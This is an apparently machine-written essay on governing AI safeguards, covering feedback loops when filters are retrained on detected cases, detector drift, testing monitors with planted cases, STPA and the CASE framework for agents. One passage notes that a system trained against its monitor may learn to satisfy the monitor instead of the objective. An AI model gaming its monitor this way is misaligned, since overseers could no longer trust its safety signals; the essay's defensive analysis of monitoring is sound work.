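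The study describes this hazard as potential, not observed. However, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, showed theoretically that repeatedly replacing such a score can worsen its real performance even as the methods for fitting it improve.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid says the simulation findings apply equally outside health care. That claim is probably too strong for content filters. Blocking a harmful reply doesn't make it harmless, so a reviewer can still label it correctly. Account suspension is closer to the hospital case, because a company that suspends a user over predicted misuse never learns what the user would have done. The company should at least record which accounts it acted on, as Vaid recommends for patients, and keep them separate when it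 evaluates or retrains the model.

### Detected cases as training data

Organizations often use what detective controls find to design new preventive ones. In one of COSO's cases, an AI assistant that drafted emails to customers sometimes included internal jargon and unpublished product plans. The company added filters and required a person to review drafts before anyone sent them. Its monitoring now flags patterns of sensitive output, and another tool suggests updates to the filters as company rules change.

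Training a new filter on detected cases is sensible, but the filter can miss the same kinds of cases the detector misses. Suppose an assistant sends 100 harmful replies a week in English and 100 in Polish, and the detector finds 90 of the English replies but only 30 of the Polish. A filter trained on these cases stops 90% of the harmful English replies and 20% of the Polish ones.

| | Before the new filter | After | Reduction |
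|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies delivered | 200 | 90 | 55% |
| Harmful replies detected | 120 | 33 | 73% |

The filter has helped, but it looks more effective than it is because most of the remaining harm is in Polish, where the detector performs worst.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied a related problem, in which a model's past outputs become part of its later training data. Retraining made models more useful but could also amplify their biases. This amplification was more stable when a model was well calibrated, which often meant sampling answers in proportion to their probability instead of always giving the most likely one. The experiments covered image classification and language models, so they support the general concern but don't measure how large the problem is for filters trained on detected misuse.

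A preventive control can also remove the evidence that would show it to be wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine does the work of the lungs. Doctors don't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. An input guardrail that blocked every question about a certain medicine could cause the same problem, because the log would contain no harmless conversations about that medicine that could be used to correct the guardrail.

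One safeguard can also distort the data for another. In another simulation by Vaid and colleagues, doctors used one model to prevent kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a second model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings prevented an injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The second model's score on a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.23 to 0.16. In an AI system, a new input guardrail could similarly leave the output filter with fewer examples of the attacks it is meant to stop.

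More generally, a system trained against its monitor may learn to satisfy the monitor instead of the objective. The best safeguard against all these loops is to keep some evidence out of them. An organisation can reserve one detector and a random sample of human-labelled cases for evaluating the system, and never use either in training. It can also use the Scottish remedy and run the old filter alongside the new one, blocking anything that either flags. That would increase false alarms, but the old filter would still block an attack it had made rare, even if the retrained filter had stopped recognising it.

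### Monitoring the monitor

Detective controls can get worse too. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system searched a company's records for suppliers that staff had entered twice. It stopped finding matches when new suppliers arrived with amounts in a local currency format. The company fixed this by converting all the currency fields to one format before the search. Until then, staff could have taken the lack of alerts to mean that there were no duplicates.

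Testing the detector before launch doesn't prevent this. *Validation is not enough* argues that hospitals treat results from old data as evidence that an AI system will stay reliable, even though working practices and computer systems keep changing. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research by Vela and colleagues that found some decline over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. It warns that this figure isn't an estimate of how many medical tools will decline, and it advises hospitals to investigate the cause of a decline before retraining.

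COSO recommends recalibrating detectors on a schedule and comparing their past results with what actually happened. It also suggests setting expiry dates for rules that suppress alerts, so that a temporary exception doesn't hide a problem for years.

Staff can also test a detector with planted cases, just as they can test a human reviewer. Suppose they plant 20 harmful cases a week and investigate if the detector misses at least four. A detector with a recall of 95% would trigger an investigation in about 1.6% of weeks. If its recall fell to 80%, the chance of an investigation would be 59% in the first week and 83% within two. Staff need to add new cases regularly, as with any fixed test set.

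The audit scheme already has a second level, which GAO calls "monitoring." In practice, the series of monitors can end with a check simple enough for a person to verify, such as counting how many of the 20 planted cases the detector caught, rather than continue endlessly.

### Alternatives to the three classes

OCEG's *A Modern Proposal* makes an older argument that the audit labels are too narrow. OCEG, which publishes a model for governance, risk management and compliance, prefers the labels "proactive", "detective" and "responsive". Proactive controls encourage good results and prevent bad ones. Detective controls also measure progress, and responsive controls include rewarding good conduct and acting on opportunities.

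This is a useful correction for AI filters, because a filter that blocks everything prevents all harmful replies but also makes the assistant useless. However, OCEG offers no evidence that its labels lead to better results, and an organisation can get the same benefit by adding a control objective, such as not refusing legitimate questions. The proposal also doesn't address systems that change, since it still sorts controls into three groups without describing how one affects another.

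Some safety engineers use the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as keeping a whole system within set limits. In this model, a controller acts on a process, receives information about the result through sensors, and uses it to choose the next action. Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, for example if the information arrives late or no longer matches the actual state of the process.

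STAMP's method of analysis is called STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system's control loops, identify actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

Suppose the photo-printing company's software erases each original after allowing time for a nightly job to copy it. After an update, the job skips large files. The erasing software still follows its rule, so the company loses photographs. An auditor who tested only the erasing rule might find nothing wrong. An STPA analyst would ask how the software detects that a copy exists, and could find the flaw before the company lost any photographs.

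Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They argue that traditional hazard analysis works best when components behave predictably and accidents come from broken parts, and that analysts can't assume either for systems that learn. They concentrate on a simple control loop and acknowledge that their work doesn't yet fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or control shared between people and AI.

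STPA is worth trying because engineers have used it for decades in other safety-critical industries. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate it on AI agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency, but a demonstration can't show that the method prevents more accidents than an ordinary review of controls. STPA supplements the audit classes. It helps a team decide which events to prevent and where controls are missing, but the team still has to check that the controls it chose worked throughout the year.

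### The CASE framework

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) make the stronger claim that organisations commit a category error when they govern AI agents with tools designed for predictable automation. Their framework has four layers, each based on an existing discipline: control theory for a single agent, the study of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, cybernetics for people supervising agents, and reliability engineering for large fleets.

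At the first layer, a guardrail's verdict goes back into the agent's planning as an instruction to proceed, refuse or revise. For groups of agents, the framework tracks *k*, the average number of further errors that each error causes. If *k* stays constant and below 1, one initial error leads on average to a total of:

total errors = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The expected total is two errors if *k* is 0.5 and ten if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Testing each agent by itself would not reveal *k*.

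The framework also ties an agent's freedom to its record through an error budget:

error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

An agent with a 99.5% target and 10,000 decisions a month has a budget of 50 errors. If it uses 40 in the first week, the company requires human approval for more of its actions. This applies COSO's idea of tolerance, but it has a weakness that Telukunta and colleagues could emphasise more. The budget counts only detected errors, so a failing detector would make the agent look safer and lead the company to let it do more without approval.

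Supervision has to meet a similar condition. People's capacity to respond, multiplied by the help they get from tools, must at least match the variety of the agents' behaviour. This is a sensible way to think about overloaded reviewers, but the paper concedes that this variety is hard to measure precisely, so an auditor can't yet calculate whether the condition is met.

Telukunta and colleagues support the framework with three studies of public information. In 62 incidents involving AI agents, they found that 82% involved more than one layer. Most incidents (84%) began with a single agent, and only 15% began with groups of agents or with human supervision, fewer than the researchers had expected. The split is partly because they assigned each incident to the first layer that could have stopped it. None of the 22 tools they examined fully covered the risks from groups of agents, and all 35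 company deployments fell into the lowest of their five maturity levels.

The last result sounds worse than it is, because the maturity score gives extra weight to a company's weakest layer and the study treated a control as absent if the company hadn't described it publicly. None of the 35 companies had published evidence of controls for groups of agents, so none could score well. The incident study also depends on judgement. Language models sorted the incidents into the framework's own categories, and the first author settled disagreements. Models from two companies had an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

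These studies suggest that the four layers are a workable way to sort failures and that controls for groups of agents are rare. They don't compare organisations that use CASE with those that don't, so they can't show that CASE reduces harm. They also don't show that the audit classes are obsolete. The framework's own controls fit those classes once we name the unwanted event.

| Control in CASE | Unwanted event | Audit class |
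|---|---|---|
| Approval before high-risk actions | Agent takes a harmful action | Preventive |
| Monitoring of how far errors spread | One agent's error reaches other agents | Detective |
| Reversal of completed actions | Agent has already taken a harmful action | Corrective |
| Freedom tied to an error budget | Agent makes further errors | Preventive |

The label for the error budget is correct but doesn't show that the budget depends on a detector. An organisation could keep the audit classes and add a column to its list of controls for the data each control relies on and the other controls that change those data. Staff would then know to check the error budget when the detector changed.
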